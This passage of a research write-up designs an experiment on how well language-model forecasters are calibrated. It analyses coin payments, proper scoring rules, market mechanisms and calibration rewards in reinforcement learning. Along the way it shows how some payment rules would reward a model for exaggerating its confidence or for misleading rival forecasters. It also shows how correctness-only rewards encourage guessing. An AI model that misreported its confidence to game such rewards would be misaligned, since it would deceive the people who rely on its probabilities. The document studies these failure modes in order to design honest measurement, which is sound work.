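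Question difficulty explains much of this. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell 74 points, from 91.8% on the medical questions to 17.6% on SimpleQA. Its average stated confidence fell only about 25 points, from around 92% to about 67%, assuming it was overconfident throughout SimpleQA. Psychologists find that people's confidence also changes less than their accuracy when a task gets harder. A forecaster can therefore seem to become better calibrated from one round to the next just because the questions got easier.

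For five of the models, Wu and colleagues also compared direct elicitation with other prompts. In self-reflection, the model answers first and then rates its answer in a second step. In top-k elicitation, it lists its k best answers (here three) with probabilities that must add up to 1, and the experimenter uses the most probable one. The last prompt combines the two. These are the BAS results on SimpleQA, where higher is better and zero is what people would get by ignoring the model:

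| Model | Direct | Self-reflection | Top-k | Top-k and self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.31 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 | −0.54 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 | −2.23 |

The top-k prompt was best for every model, and for Llama it removed more than nine tenths of the loss. It may have worked simply by lowering confidence. Three probabilities that add up to 1 leave less for the first answer, and almost anything that lowers confidence will help on questions that models mostly get wrong. Accuracy and the ranking of right and wrong answers hardly changed, which fits this explanation. The same prompt might make a model underconfident on easier questions, but the comparison covers only SimpleQA.

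Top-k elicitation doesn't carry over directly to a forecaster that predicts whether another model's answer is right, since there are only two outcomes. The closest equivalent is to ask for the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" together. It's unclear whether that would help, so a small trial on separate questions should compare it with asking for a single probability. After that, the prompt has to stay the same in every condition, since a change of wording can alter a score more than several rounds of feedback do.

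None of the twelve models is among the strongest available in late 2026. Stronger models in the benchmark tended to have more reliable confidence, so these ECEs may overstate the problem for current models. But Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* notes that Cash and colleagues collected data over two years, using updated versions of the chatbots, and still found overconfidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also had Brier scores no better than the base rate's when judging scientific hypotheses. The follow-up should measure how overconfident its own forecasters are before giving them any feedback.

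### Separating coins from feedback

The pilot's two conditions differed in both the response and the feedback, besides the wording of the prompts. Crossing the form of the response with the form of the feedback gives six conditions, or arms:

| Response | Outcomes only | Outcomes and score | Outcomes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with a stake | A | B | C |
| Probability | D | E | F |

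All the prompts in a row explain the payoff or scoring rule in the same words, and the arms differ only in what the forecaster sees after each round. In D it sees which answers were right. In E it also sees its Brier score for each forecast and its average so far, and in F it sees the same results converted to coins. Comparing D with E shows whether scores add anything to the outcomes alone. Any difference between E and F comes from the coins, provided that the conversion gives the forecaster no reason to misreport, which takes some care to ensure.

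The score in B is the forecaster's net winnings at even odds, shown as points, and C shows them as coins. Each round in A, B and C should begin with the same budget. Otherwise a forecaster that did well early would have more to stake later, and its stakes would partly reflect past luck.

Stakes aren't probabilities, so the first row has no reliability term. One solution is to end every run with an extra round in which all the forecasters state probabilities and receive no feedback. If betting teaches a forecaster something about its confidence, the effect should appear in that round. A seventh arm in which the forecaster states probabilities throughout and never sees an outcome would show how much forecasts change through repetition alone.

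The prompts should also give every forecaster the same role, which the pilot's prompts did not, and all forecasters should use the same reasoning settings. The feedback should omit labels such as "overconfident", which appeared in the record that Fang and colleagues used, unless a separate arm tests them.

### What a simple tally can achieve

A forecaster can improve a lot in this test just by learning the success rates of the six answering models. The next table gives the Brier scores of some simple forecasts on the pilot's questions.

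| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.250 |
| The overall success rate, 73% | 0.198 |
| Each model's own success rate | 0.104 |
| Each model's own rates for yes/no and numerical questions | 0.097 |

The last three use hindsight, because the rates come from the same answers that the forecasts are about. But a forecaster can get most of the benefit by keeping a tally. For each answering model, it adds one to the number of right answers so far, divides by the number of answers plus two, and gives the result as its forecast. In the first round, every forecast is 50% and the expected Brier score is 0.25. The expected score falls to 0.108 after 25 answers from each model and to 0.105 after 75, so almost all the improvement comes between the first round and the second.

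Something like this probably happened in the pilot, where three betting runs seem to have settled on a rule of always backing the four strong models and never the two weak ones. From these runs' results from the second round on and the rule's overall accuracy of 86.2%, we can calculate the rule's accuracy in each round.

| Round | Fixed rule | Betting | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3% | 75.3% | 79.4% |
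| 2 | 80.0% | 79.1% | 74.7% |
| 3 | 88.0% | 84.4% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 89.3% | 87.2% | 82.3% |

The betting forecasters began 12 points behind the rule and were within a point of it after one round of feedback. They then stayed two to four points behind. In the last round, eight of the nine betting runs were right either 88.0% or 89.3% of the time, so most were following the rule or something very close to it. The control forecasters remained five to eight points behind throughout. The betting prompt seems to have made forecasters quicker to dismiss the weak models, which is a sensible way to win coins but has little to do with calibration.

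The table also shows that the second round was unusually hard for anyone using the rule. The rule is fixed, yet its accuracy rises by nine points from the second round to the fourth. Question order therefore explains part of the steady rise in the betting condition after round 1. All the runs seem to have used the same order. In the follow-up, each run should have its own random order, with the same set of orders in every arm.

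Even the reliability term alone can improve just because a forecaster has learned base rates. Suppose a forecaster gives strong models a 90% chance of being right and weak models a 50% chance, when they are actually right 94% and 30% of the time. Its reliability term is about 0.014. If it learns the weak models' success rate and lowers its forecast for them to 30%, the term falls to 0.001. The forecaster is now better calibrated on these questions, but it has only learned how often the weak models are right.

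The football study has a similar difficulty. ChatGPT's estimates of its weekly hit rate had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. Its actual hit rate had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, about what luck alone would produce with 12 to 16 games a week and a two-in-three chance of picking each winner. An estimate of two thirds every week would have been off by roughly 10 points on average, and ChatGPT's estimates were off by 9.4. ChatGPT was calibrated, but it could have been so by knowing only its average hit rate.

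Comparing forecasts about one answering model at a time tests whether a forecaster can distinguish the questions that model gets right from those it gets wrong. A tally gives every question in a round the same forecast for a given model, so its AUROC within that model is 0.5. A forecaster that does better must be using information about the questions, for example that Gemma got 47% of the yes/no questions right but only 9% of the numerical ones. The experimenter can then check whether the different forecasts for a model match the observed rates, as well as whether their average does.

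The extra round at the end allows a stricter test if it includes answering models the forecaster hasn't seen and questions on another topic. A tally of earlier results doesn't help with a new model, but a forecaster that has learned to correct its own overconfidence should still be better calibrated on the new models than one that never received feedback.

The new models should include a strong one and a weak one. In the pilot, forecasters mostly overestimated the weak models, so they might learn from the feedback only to lower every percentage. This would look like excellent calibration if all the new models were weak, but it would make the forecasts worse for a model that is right 95% of the time.

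### What models have learned from feedback so far

In the nine-job experiment of Barkan and colleagues, the models had only one base rate to learn, a 50% chance that they could do any given job. The prompt nearly gave them the answer by including a warning that accepting a job and failing "indicates that you were overconfident" and that the model should be more judicious in future. Even so, GPT-4.1's average stated chance of success hardly changed over the nine jobs, and its profit stayed near zero. Like Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models raised their profits mostly by declining more jobs. Most models became only slightly better at telling which jobs they could do, and several smaller ones became worse.

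The experiment may be a slightly unfair test of the models. A model learned the outcome only if it accepted the job, so a cautious model got less feedback. Eight earlier jobs also provide little evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts at 80% and gives that estimate the weight of ten observations. After four successes and four failures, it should estimate 67%, since 12 of its 18 real and imagined observations are successes. A model can therefore reasonably keep its estimate above 50%, but hardly changing it is more difficult to justify.

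Barkan and colleagues also turned off the models' hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before stating its chance of solving it. This makes sense when a model forecasts its own success, but it may have made learning harder. A model that forecasts other models' answers can be allowed to reason, since working out the solution doesn't reveal whether Claude 3 Haiku found it.

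In another of their experiments, models worked on long programming tasks and stated their chance of success after every step. They could see how the work was going but didn't learn any final results. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models at the tasks, became much less so. More information in the conversation therefore isn't enough to improve calibration.

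In the fifty-round game of Fang and colleagues, the record alone lowered every model's average ECE, by between 0.010 for gpt-oss-20B and 0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC rose for two models and fell for the other two, so the record mainly changed the level of stated confidence. Llama was still far too confident on grade-school mathematics problems. Its average stated confidence fell from about 96% without the record to about 89% with it, while its accuracy went from 13% to 12%.

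Longer records weren't clearly better. When the models also reasoned step by step, ten scored questions worked about as well as fifty, and on one set of questions a record of a hundred raised Llama's ECE from 0.329 to 0.382. Fang and colleagues suspect that a longer record obscures the useful signal. In the pilot, a forecaster had 450 outcomes in its conversation by the fourth round. It might therefore learn more from a short summary of the scores, such as the average forecast and the share of right answers in each range, than from a complete list. Every arm with scores or coins should get any such summary in the same form.

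These results make it likely that some forecasters in the follow-up will lower their percentages after seeing failures. It is much less clear how much of this change will carry over to new answering models, because the forecasters in the pilot could rely on a tally and the models in the other experiments judged only themselves.

### Fixing the analysis before the first run

A sensible main result would be the change in the reliability term from the first round to the fourth, compared between arms D and E. The second would be the difference between those arms on the new models in the extra round. Both results should appear alongside the Brier score and resolution.

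The reliability term can improve between rounds even if calibration does not. For a calibrated forecaster that spreads its 150 forecasts evenly over ten bins, chance alone adds about 0.011 to the term. Suppose the forecaster then learns to forecast 94% for the strong models and 30% for the weak ones. Its forecasts now fill only two bins, and chance adds only about 0.002. The measured term improves by 0.009, although the forecaster was calibrated all along. To correct for this, the analyst can simulate a perfectly calibrated forecaster for each round and subtract its average reliability term from the measured one before comparing rounds.

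The pilot's answers also give a rough estimate of how correlated errors on the same question are. If the six answering models had succeeded independently, at their own success rates, the number of right answers per question would have had a variance of 0.62. The actual variance was 0.79. On this estimate, the average of 150 outcomes is about as uncertain as the average of 117 independent ones. This implies a weaker correlation than the 0.2 assumed earlier for illustration, but a hundred questions are too few to be sure.

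The number of runs needed depends on how much results vary between runs. In the pilot, the improvement from round 1 to round 4 had a standard deviation of about 6.7 points across runs of the same condition, and the two conditions differed by 9.1 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference half that large, an experimenter would need about 35 runs in each arm. With six arms, that makes 210 runs and 126,000 forecasts, not counting the extra round. If each reply covers 150 forecasts, the experiment requires 840 replies, which is manageable through a programming interface but impractical by hand.

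Testing whether coins help more with probabilities than with stakes takes twice as many runs per arm as comparing two arms, for an effect of the same size, because it compares one difference between arms with another, which doubles the variance. An experimenter with a small budget could drop the first row of the table and concentrate on D, E and F.

These figures are for accuracy, and nobody knows yet how much the reliability term varies from run to run. The experimenter could estimate this with a few trial runs on separate questions, then fix the number of runs before starting the real test. Some of the money would probably be better spent on more questions, because extra runs can't reduce the chance error that comes from testing Haiku on these particular hundred questions, while using four hundred would halve it.

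## Paying scores in pseudo-money without rewarding dishonest forecasts

The proposed follow-up would pay forecasters in coins, which would convey the same information as their Brier scores more intuitively. This works only if an honest forecast earns at least as many coins on average as any other forecast. Some natural payment rules fail this condition, even when they start from a proper score.

### A fixed payment for each forecast

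The safest design pays for every forecast separately, by a formula that is a straight line in the Brier score:

$$\text{coins}=10{,}000\times\left(0.25-(q-y)^2\right).$$

A forecaster that says 50% gets nothing whatever happens. A perfect forecast earns 2,500 coins, and being certain and wrong costs 7,500.

Suppose the true probability is 80% and the forecaster knows it. If it says 80%, it gains 2,100 coins when the event happens and loses 3,900 when it doesn't, for an average gain of 900. If it says 100%, it gains 2,500 or loses 7,500 and averages only 500. For any belief p and report q, the average is

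$$10{,}000\times\left((p-0.5)^2-(q-p)^2\right),$$

so a misreport always costs coins and an honest forecaster never expects to lose any. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, gives the general principle that multiplying a proper score by a constant and adding another constant keeps it proper. (The multiplier has to be negative here, because a lower Brier score should earn more coins.)

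The totals are easy to interpret by comparison with simple forecasters. Over the pilot's 600 predictions per run, a forecaster that always predicted 50% would end with as many coins as it started with. One that always predicted the overall success rate of 73% would gain about 310,000 coins, and one that predicted each answering model's success rate would gain about 880,000.

In the 80% example, the forecaster that says 100% gets 400 more coins than the honest one whenever the event happens, which is four times out of five. Feedback on single questions could therefore easily teach a model to exaggerate. Over a round of 150 independent forecasts like this one, the honest forecaster earns more coins in total more than 99% of the time, so the feedback should show the total for the round at least as prominently as the individual payments.

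### A bankroll that compounds

Real bettors usually have more to stake after they win, and an experimenter might want the coins to work that way too. The scorer can start the forecaster with a bankroll and, after each forecast, multiply it by 2q if the event happened and by 2(1 − q) if it didn't. After n forecasts, the bankroll B satisfies

$$\ln B_n=\ln B_0+n\ln 2-\sum_{i=1}^n L_i,$$

where L is the log score of each forecast. Apart from a constant that is the same for everyone, the logarithm of the bankroll is minus the total log score. For example, a forecaster says 80%, 60% and 30% for three events, and only the first happens. The multipliers are 1.6, 0.8 and 1.4, so the bankroll grows by a factor of 1.79. The logarithm of 1.79 is 0.58, which is also three times ln 2 (2.08) minus the total log score (1.50).

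These are the multipliers of a Kelly bettor at even odds. Kelly betting is equivalent to staking the whole bankroll each time, with a share q on the event and 1 − q against it. The winning share doubles and the other is lost. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) extends this to any fair odds. If the market gives the event probability m and the event happens, the bankroll is multiplied by q/m, which is 2q when m = 0.5.

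The forecaster can still state 150 probabilities at once. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the scorer can apply the multipliers one by one, and the forecaster never has to divide a budget among its bets.

The trap is in the instructions. If the event has an 80% chance, the average multiplier is

$$0.8\times 2q+0.2\times 2(1-q)=0.4+1.2q.$$

Each forecast multiplies the expected balance by 1.36 for an honest forecaster and by 1.6 for one that says 100%. A model that follows an instruction to maximise its expected final balance should therefore say 100%. After ten such forecasts, its expected balance is 110 times the starting amount, compared with 22 times for the honest forecaster, but there is an 89% chance that it has nothing left. Over 150 forecasts, its chance of keeping any coins is about three in a quadrillion, and its enormous expected balance comes entirely from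 that chance.

The pilot's instruction to maximise the bankroll would be a poor choice here, because it doesn't say whether to care about the average or the typical result. The best report depends on both the payment formula and the goal:

| Payment | Goal in the prompt | Best report if the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Highest expected balance | 80% |
| Fixed, with 10,000 coins in hand | Highest expected logarithm of the balance | 72% |
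| Compounding | Highest expected balance | 100% |
| Compounding | Highest expected logarithm of the balance | 80% |

The second row is for a single question, and the distortion depends on how many coins the forecaster already has. With a million coins, the best report would be 79.9%.

An experimenter can also tell the model that honest forecasts are its best strategy. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the model the quadratic scoring formula for both outcomes, then explained that reporting its exact subjective probability gives the highest expected score. This is true with the fixed payment, but would be false if the model had to maximise the expected value of a compounding bankroll.

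Compounding also has a practical drawback, because the bankroll can grow too large to be intuitive feedback. A forecaster given each answering model's success rate would multiply its bankroll by about 1.42 per forecast, or by more than 10^91 over 600 forecasts.

### Points that people can read

Taking the logarithm of the multiplier makes the numbers manageable again, and the result is almost exactly the points system that Greenberg designed for Calibrate Your Judgment, an app that trains people to make calibrated predictions. On a true/false question, the user picks an answer and states a confidence q between 50% and 99%. The points are

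$$10\times\frac{\ln(2q)}{\ln(1.98)}\ \text{if right},\qquad 10\times\frac{\ln(2(1-q))}{\ln(1.98)}\ \text{if wrong}.$$

The denominator only sets the scale, so that the best possible prediction earns 10 points. Next to the fixed coin payment, the system looks like this:

| Confidence in the chosen answer | Points if right | Points if wrong | Coins if right | Coins if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
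| 60% | 2.7 | −3.3 | 900 | −1,100 |
| 80% | 6.9 | −13.4 | 2,100 | −3,900 |
| 90% | 8.6 | −23.6 | 2,400 | −5,600 |
| 99% | 10 | −57.3 | 2,499 | −7,301 |

Greenberg tested different versions on users and found that people were confused when they gained points for a wrong answer or lost them for a right one. They also expected no points for admitting complete uncertainty. The standard quadratic score violates both expectations, since it gives positive points even to someone who put only 30% on the correct answer. Subtracting the score of a 50% forecast fixes this, and the 0.25 in the coin formula serves the same purpose.

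The 99% limit exists partly because one terrible prediction under the log score could permanently ruin a user's total. Greenberg also suspects that a few huge losses would make people afraid to state high confidence at all. Finally, becoming calibrated about one-in-a-thousand events would take far too many practice questions, for a language model with 600 forecasts as much as for a person. A model might not become afraid, but it could well lower all its percentages after seeing −57 next to one of them.

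The coins are the better choice if the Brier score is the main measure, because total coins rank forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores. Showing a forecaster log points while judging it by its Brier score would still reward honesty, but a round that looks good on one score could look bad on the other.

Greenberg's general formula subtracts whatever score a random guess would have received. This changes the payment by an amount that depends on the outcome but not on the forecast, so it can't create a reason to misreport. The same argument allows any reference forecast m that the forecaster doesn't control:

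$$\text{coins}=10{,}000\times\left((m-y)^2-(q-y)^2\right).$$

In the follow-up, m could be the answering model's success rate in earlier rounds. A forecaster that always repeated that rate would earn nothing. To earn coins, it would have to distinguish questions the model is more likely to get right from those it is less likely to get right. Gemma, for example, got 22% right overall, but 47% on yes/no questions and 9% on numerical ones. A forecaster that knew those two rates would average about 630 coins per yes/no question and 170 per numerical question.

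### Risk aversion and prizes

An honest forecast maximises expected coins, but a forecaster may care about something else. Suppose it values money by a function u, and let W₁ and W₀ be its balance if the event does and doesn't happen. Under the fixed payment its best report satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{u'(W_1)}{u'(W_0)},$$

where u′ is the value of one more coin. If an extra coin is always worth the same, q equals p. A risk-averse forecaster values a coin more when it is poorer. If p is above 50%, it is poorer when the event fails to happen, so the last fraction is below 1 and the report moves towards 50%. This is why the second row of the earlier table says 72%.

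Loss aversion can have a much larger effect, because it matters even when the amounts are small. In Fleming and Dolan's betting experiment, losses counted 2.74 times as much as gains on average. A forecaster that weighs losses this way and believes an event is 80% likely would do best to report 59%. With any belief between 27% and 73%, it would do best to report exactly 50%, where it can't lose. It would look very underconfident even if its beliefs were perfectly calibrated.

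Adding 7,500 coins to every payment would make them all positive, so none would look like a loss, though the forecaster might still treat anything below its usual income as one. A 50% forecast would also no longer pay zero, which was convenient.

The economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed a more thorough remedy, which is to reward forecasters with a chance of winning a fixed prize. After the outcome is known, the forecaster wins the prize with probability 1 − (q − y)². If it believes an event is 80% likely, an honest report gives it an 84% chance of the prize on average, and a report of 100% gives it 80%. Because the only possible results are winning and not winning, a forecaster that prefers winning should want the highest chance, however much it dislikes risk. A single draw for a whole run also works if the chance of winning is 1 minus the average Brier score.

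The prize draw is a good solution for people, at least if they understand it. For a language model, the prize is as fictional as the coins, and the draw adds noise to the feedback because a model could forecast very well and win nothing. It seems simpler to keep the fixed payment and tell the model that its goal is the highest expected total. If the forecasts still cluster around 50%, the experimenter could try the prize draw on separate questions to see whether risk aversion is the cause.

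### Bankruptcy and rank

The pilot ended a run if the balance fell below one coin. This never happened, but such a rule can distort forecasts in either direction. Suppose a forecaster on its last question has 2,000 coins, can't lose more than that, and believes its answer is 80% likely to be correct. If the answer is wrong, it loses all 2,000 coins whether it reported 80% or 100%. On average, it gains 1,280 coins by reporting 80% and 1,600 by reporting 100%.

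If many questions remain and bankruptcy would end the run, the same forecaster should understate its confidence. By saying 67%, it limits its loss to just under 2,000 coins and avoids bankruptcy, but gives up about 170 coins on average. That is a small amount if it can expect to earn 900 coins on each of the next hundred questions.

The fixed payment doesn't need a bankruptcy rule, because the formula doesn't use the forecaster's balance, which can go negative. An experimenter who wants to avoid negative balances could start each forecaster with 4.5 million coins, enough to cover 600 confident mistakes.

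Prizes for rank can encourage dishonest forecasts even when every payment uses a proper scoring rule. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has an 80% chance, and whoever earns more coins on it wins a prize. If one says 80%, the other can say 81% and win whenever the event happens. The first should then say 82%, and they keep outbidding each other until both say 100%.

A forecaster that is behind may instead have its best chance of the prize if it states less confidence than it has. Suppose it trails by 2,000 coins before the last question, and its rival will say 80%. Saying 100% gains at most 400 coins on the rival, which isn't enough. If it says 60% and the event doesn't happen, it loses 1,100 coins while the rival loses 3,900, so it wins the contest 20% of the time. The follow-up should therefore leave out leaderboards, and shouldn't tell a forecaster how the others are doing.

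### Letting the forecaster choose a stake

It may be tempting to combine the pilot's stakes with a proper score, so that the forecaster states both a probability and an amount s, and receives

$$s\times\left(0.25-(q-y)^2\right).$$

The honest report is still the best one for any positive stake s, because s multiplies the payment for every report equally. An honest forecaster with belief p has an expected gain of s(p − 0.5)², which grows with s unless p is exactly 50%. To maximize its expected coins, a forecaster that believes 51% should therefore report 51% and stake the limit. If the limit is 100,000 coins, its expected gain is only 10 coins, but any smaller stake would reduce that gain.

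The stake therefore doesn't measure confidence, and it gives some forecasts more weight than others for no good reason. A budget for the round would bring back the pilot's problem, since the forecaster would put its money on the most extreme probabilities and the minimum on the rest. Large stakes would also increase the effect of risk aversion, which could distort the forecast.

The forecaster's choice of stake, s, also depends on the constant in the formula. If the payment is s(1 − (q − y)²), which is never negative, the forecaster should stake the maximum even on a coin toss. If it is −s(q − y)², the forecaster should stake as little as possible on everything except certainties. An experimenter who wants the score to measure calibration should use the same stake for every forecast.

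### Several forecasters and one pot of money

Todasco also imagines markets in which several forecaster models compete, for example to predict which version of a model will do best on a set of tasks. Two well-known mechanisms allow such competition while keeping the payments proper.

In the economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, forecasters take turns changing a single public probability. The rule pays each forecaster the improvement in score from the old probability to the new one. This is the formula with a reference forecast, where m is now the previous forecaster's probability. Suppose the probability starts at 50%, forecaster A moves it to 80%, and forecaster B moves it to 90%.

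| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| A gets | 2,100 | −3,900 |
| B gets | 300 | −1,700 |
| Organiser pays in total | 2,400 | −5,600 |

The intermediate payments cancel, so the organiser pays only for the difference between the first and last probabilities. If the first probability is 50%, the organiser pays at most 2,500 coins, however many forecasters take part. Hanson's best-known version uses the log score, which makes A's payment proportional to ln(0.8/0.5), the logarithm of a Kelly bettor's multiplier when the market probability is 50%.

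A forecaster that moves the market only once expects to earn the most by reporting its true belief, but one that can move again can sometimes earn more by misleading others first. Suppose forecaster A believes the probability is 80% but first moves the market down to 20%. If this misleads forecaster B into lowering it to 10%, A can then raise it to 80%. A's two moves earn it 2,200 coins on average, compared with 900 for a single honest move. It is therefore safer to give each forecaster one turn per question.

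Even then, the market is a poor test of calibration. B sees A's probability before giving its own, so B may look well calibrated only because A is. Forecasters who move early on easy questions also collect most of the coins, so the order in which forecasters move would have to be random.

Nicolas Lambert and colleagues designed a mechanism in which the forecasters report at the same time and pay each other. Each states a probability and puts down a stake. The forecaster's score is 1 − (q − y)², and its gain is its stake times the difference between its own score and the average score, weighted by stakes. For example:

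| Forecaster | Stake | Forecast | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 90% | 112.5 | −337.5 |
| B | 3,000 | 60% | −112.5 | 337.5 |

The gains always add up to zero, so the organiser pays nothing, and nobody can lose more than their stake. A's report affects the average score as well as A's own, but A's stake is only part of the total, so a better score always earns A more. A's expected gain is 67.5 coins if A's probability is right, and B's is the same if B's probability is right. They can't both be right, so at least one of them will gain less than that on average.

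The choice of stake has the same weakness as before, because a forecaster that expects to beat the others gains by staking more. Each additional coin adds less, though, because the forecaster's larger stake pulls the average towards its own score. Equal stakes avoid this and make the payment proportional to how far a forecaster's score is above the average.

Beuoy describes a third arrangement, a contest between Kelly bettors. Bob and Alice each have $50. He gives the home team an 80% chance of winning a basketball game and she gives it 50%. Their bets match at a price of 65%, the average of their probabilities weighted by bankroll. Bob bets $21.43 on the home team at that price. If the home team wins, he has $61.54 and Alice has $38.46.

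Bob's share of the money, 61.5%, is also the probability that Bayes' theorem would give to his model being correct, if both models were equally likely at the start. The bankrolls can therefore also serve as weights for combining the forecasts. This holds only if Bob and Alice follow Kelly's rule, which the scorer can ensure by asking for probabilities and placing the bets itself. Even then, a model that knew the formula could raise its expected balance by exaggerating its confidence.

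All these mechanisms are more useful for getting one good forecast from several models than for testing whether a particular model is calibrated. The follow-up doesn't need them if each forecaster works alone under the fixed payment.

### Do fictional coins change what models do?

It is far from clear that any of these incentives affect a language model's forecasts. If they don't, an incentive to exaggerate won't harm the test, and a proper payment won't improve it.

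The pilot can't settle this because its betting and control prompts differed in many ways. Todasco suggests that a falling bankroll may be a "louder" signal to a model than the word "wrong". But no forecaster's balance fell over any full round, so the models never received that signal at the level of a round.

Profits in coins sometimes rose even as accuracy fell. One Mistral run had the lowest accuracy of the nine betting runs and was the only one to get worse between the first round and the last, from 79.3% to 76.0%. Its balance still rose every time, and its profit grew from about 0.6 million coins in the first round to about 2.5 million in the fourth, because it had more to stake. Under a fixed payment, a forecaster whose Brier score got worse would have earned less.

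The final balances also reflected how boldly the models bet. Another Mistral run and a Qwen run were equally accurate in each of the last three rounds, but the Mistral run finished with 5.0 million coins and the Qwen run with 9.1 million. The Qwen run had done somewhat better in the first round, but that explains only part of the difference. A second Qwen run staked one coin on each of its 150 predictions in the first round and was right 70% of the time. In the second round it bet far more and nearly doubled its money, though its accuracy rose only slightly, to 74.7%.

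Fang and colleagues came closer to testing the incentive itself. They compared the log score with an improper rule and found almost no difference in calibration afterwards. Sun and colleagues explained the quadratic score in their prompt, but we can't tell from this whether the incentive matters because they didn't compare that prompt with one that left the score out.

The compounding bankroll allows a simple test of whether forecasters respond to incentives. On a separate set of questions, the experimenter can tell one group to maximise the expected balance and another to maximise the expected logarithm of the balance, with everything else the same. If the first group says 100% much more often, the forecasters do respond to incentives, and the payment formula needs to be designed with care. If the forecasts are the same, the coins probably serve only as feedback, though some forecasters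 may have failed to work out the best strategy. Asking them afterwards which report would have been best could help separate these explanations.

### Do their bets match what they say?

Asking for a probability makes little sense if models don't act on it. Pal and colleagues (2025) report in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* that models on a betting market often didn't bet in the direction of their own beliefs. This happened even with strong models that were accurate or well calibrated on the task. In such cases a bet would be a misleading guide to the model's probability, and a larger stake would make it more misleading.

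More recent results are better, at least for strong models. Sun and colleagues gave models a table of past cases with up to five yes/no features and asked for the probability of a positive outcome in a new case. In separate conversations, the models had to decide whether to label the new case positive, under nine different sets of penalties for the two kinds of mistake. With medium reasoning effort, 98.4% of GPT-5.5's decisions were the ones its stated probabilities implied, compared with 87.0% without reasoning.

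They then gave GPT-5.5 its own stated probability without the table and asked it to decide again. Agreement was 100% with reasoning but only 87.7% without. This suggests that, without reasoning, the model has trouble working out what a probability implies under given costs, although Sun and colleagues note that it may not have fully accepted the probability it was given. A forecaster with this difficulty would choose stakes badly but could still state a good percentage.

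The nine decisions also test a model's consistency without using its stated probability. As the threshold rises, a consistent model should switch from positive to negative only once. If it switches back and forth, its decisions don't imply any single probability. On cases with five features, GPT-5.5 always switched only once with reasoning, and did so 84% of the time without it. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so 45% of the time.

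These decisions were about costs, and calling a choice a bet can change the result. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* presented the same choice as a probability threshold, as a pair of costs, and as a bet that wins 2, 4, 9 or 19 points or loses one. The weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was presented as a bet. The strongest models showed almost no such effect. For the best models, a single stated probability also had over 90% of the predictive power of the model's answers to all the other prompts combined.

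There is still some reason to collect both a probability and a stake. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether decisions contain information about the outcome that the stated probabilities leave out. Its results indicate that they did on questions about heart disease. An experimenter could ask for both, pay only for the probability, and see whether the stake improves the prediction of who was right. The stake should come second so that it can't influence the probability.

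*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that a model can act in line with its stated confidence, as when its bets match its probabilities, and still be badly miscalibrated, or be well calibrated and act incoherently. In that paper's game of hidden information, testing models on isolated positions overstated their performance during play by 28.4 percentage points in one seat and 41.2 in the other. The follow-up should therefore ask for probabilities in the same conversation in which the forecaster receives its coins, because asking separately, without the history, might give a much more flattering result.

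## Using proper scores as training rewards

So far, the forecaster has received all its feedback as text, which may not affect its forecasts. A developer who can change a model's weights can use a proper score more directly, through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better-rewarded responses more likely. This changes the model even if showing it the scores as text would not. The result depends on which behaviour earns the highest reward and whether the algorithm moves the model towards it.

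### Rewarding only correct answers

Developers usually train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Like most benchmarks, this reward encourages guessing, because "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer. If the model also states a confidence, the reward doesn't depend on it, so training changes it only as a side effect.

To measure the side effect, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. They left out one or both of those paragraphs in two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess or rely on memory. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. But the trained model's Brier score and ECE were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same as for a model that always gives 100% confidence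 and is wrong 37% of the time.

### Adding a Brier term

Their remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier score from the reward for correctness. An answer with stated confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\left(1-(1-q)^2\right)-(1-p)\,q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

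Damani and colleagues prove two things about this reward, and both follow from the right-hand side. For any given answer, the best confidence to state is its true chance of being right, because any other q makes the last term worse. With honest confidence the expected reward is p², so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right, even if it knows the chances of a worse answer more precisely. For example, the expected reward is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0.04 for one with a 20% chance.

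The table compares RLCR with the original model, with training on correctness alone, and with a method that needs more compute, in which a second copy of the model learns to predict whether the first's answers are correct. The last column is an average over six other sets of questions, on trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on other tasks |
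|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

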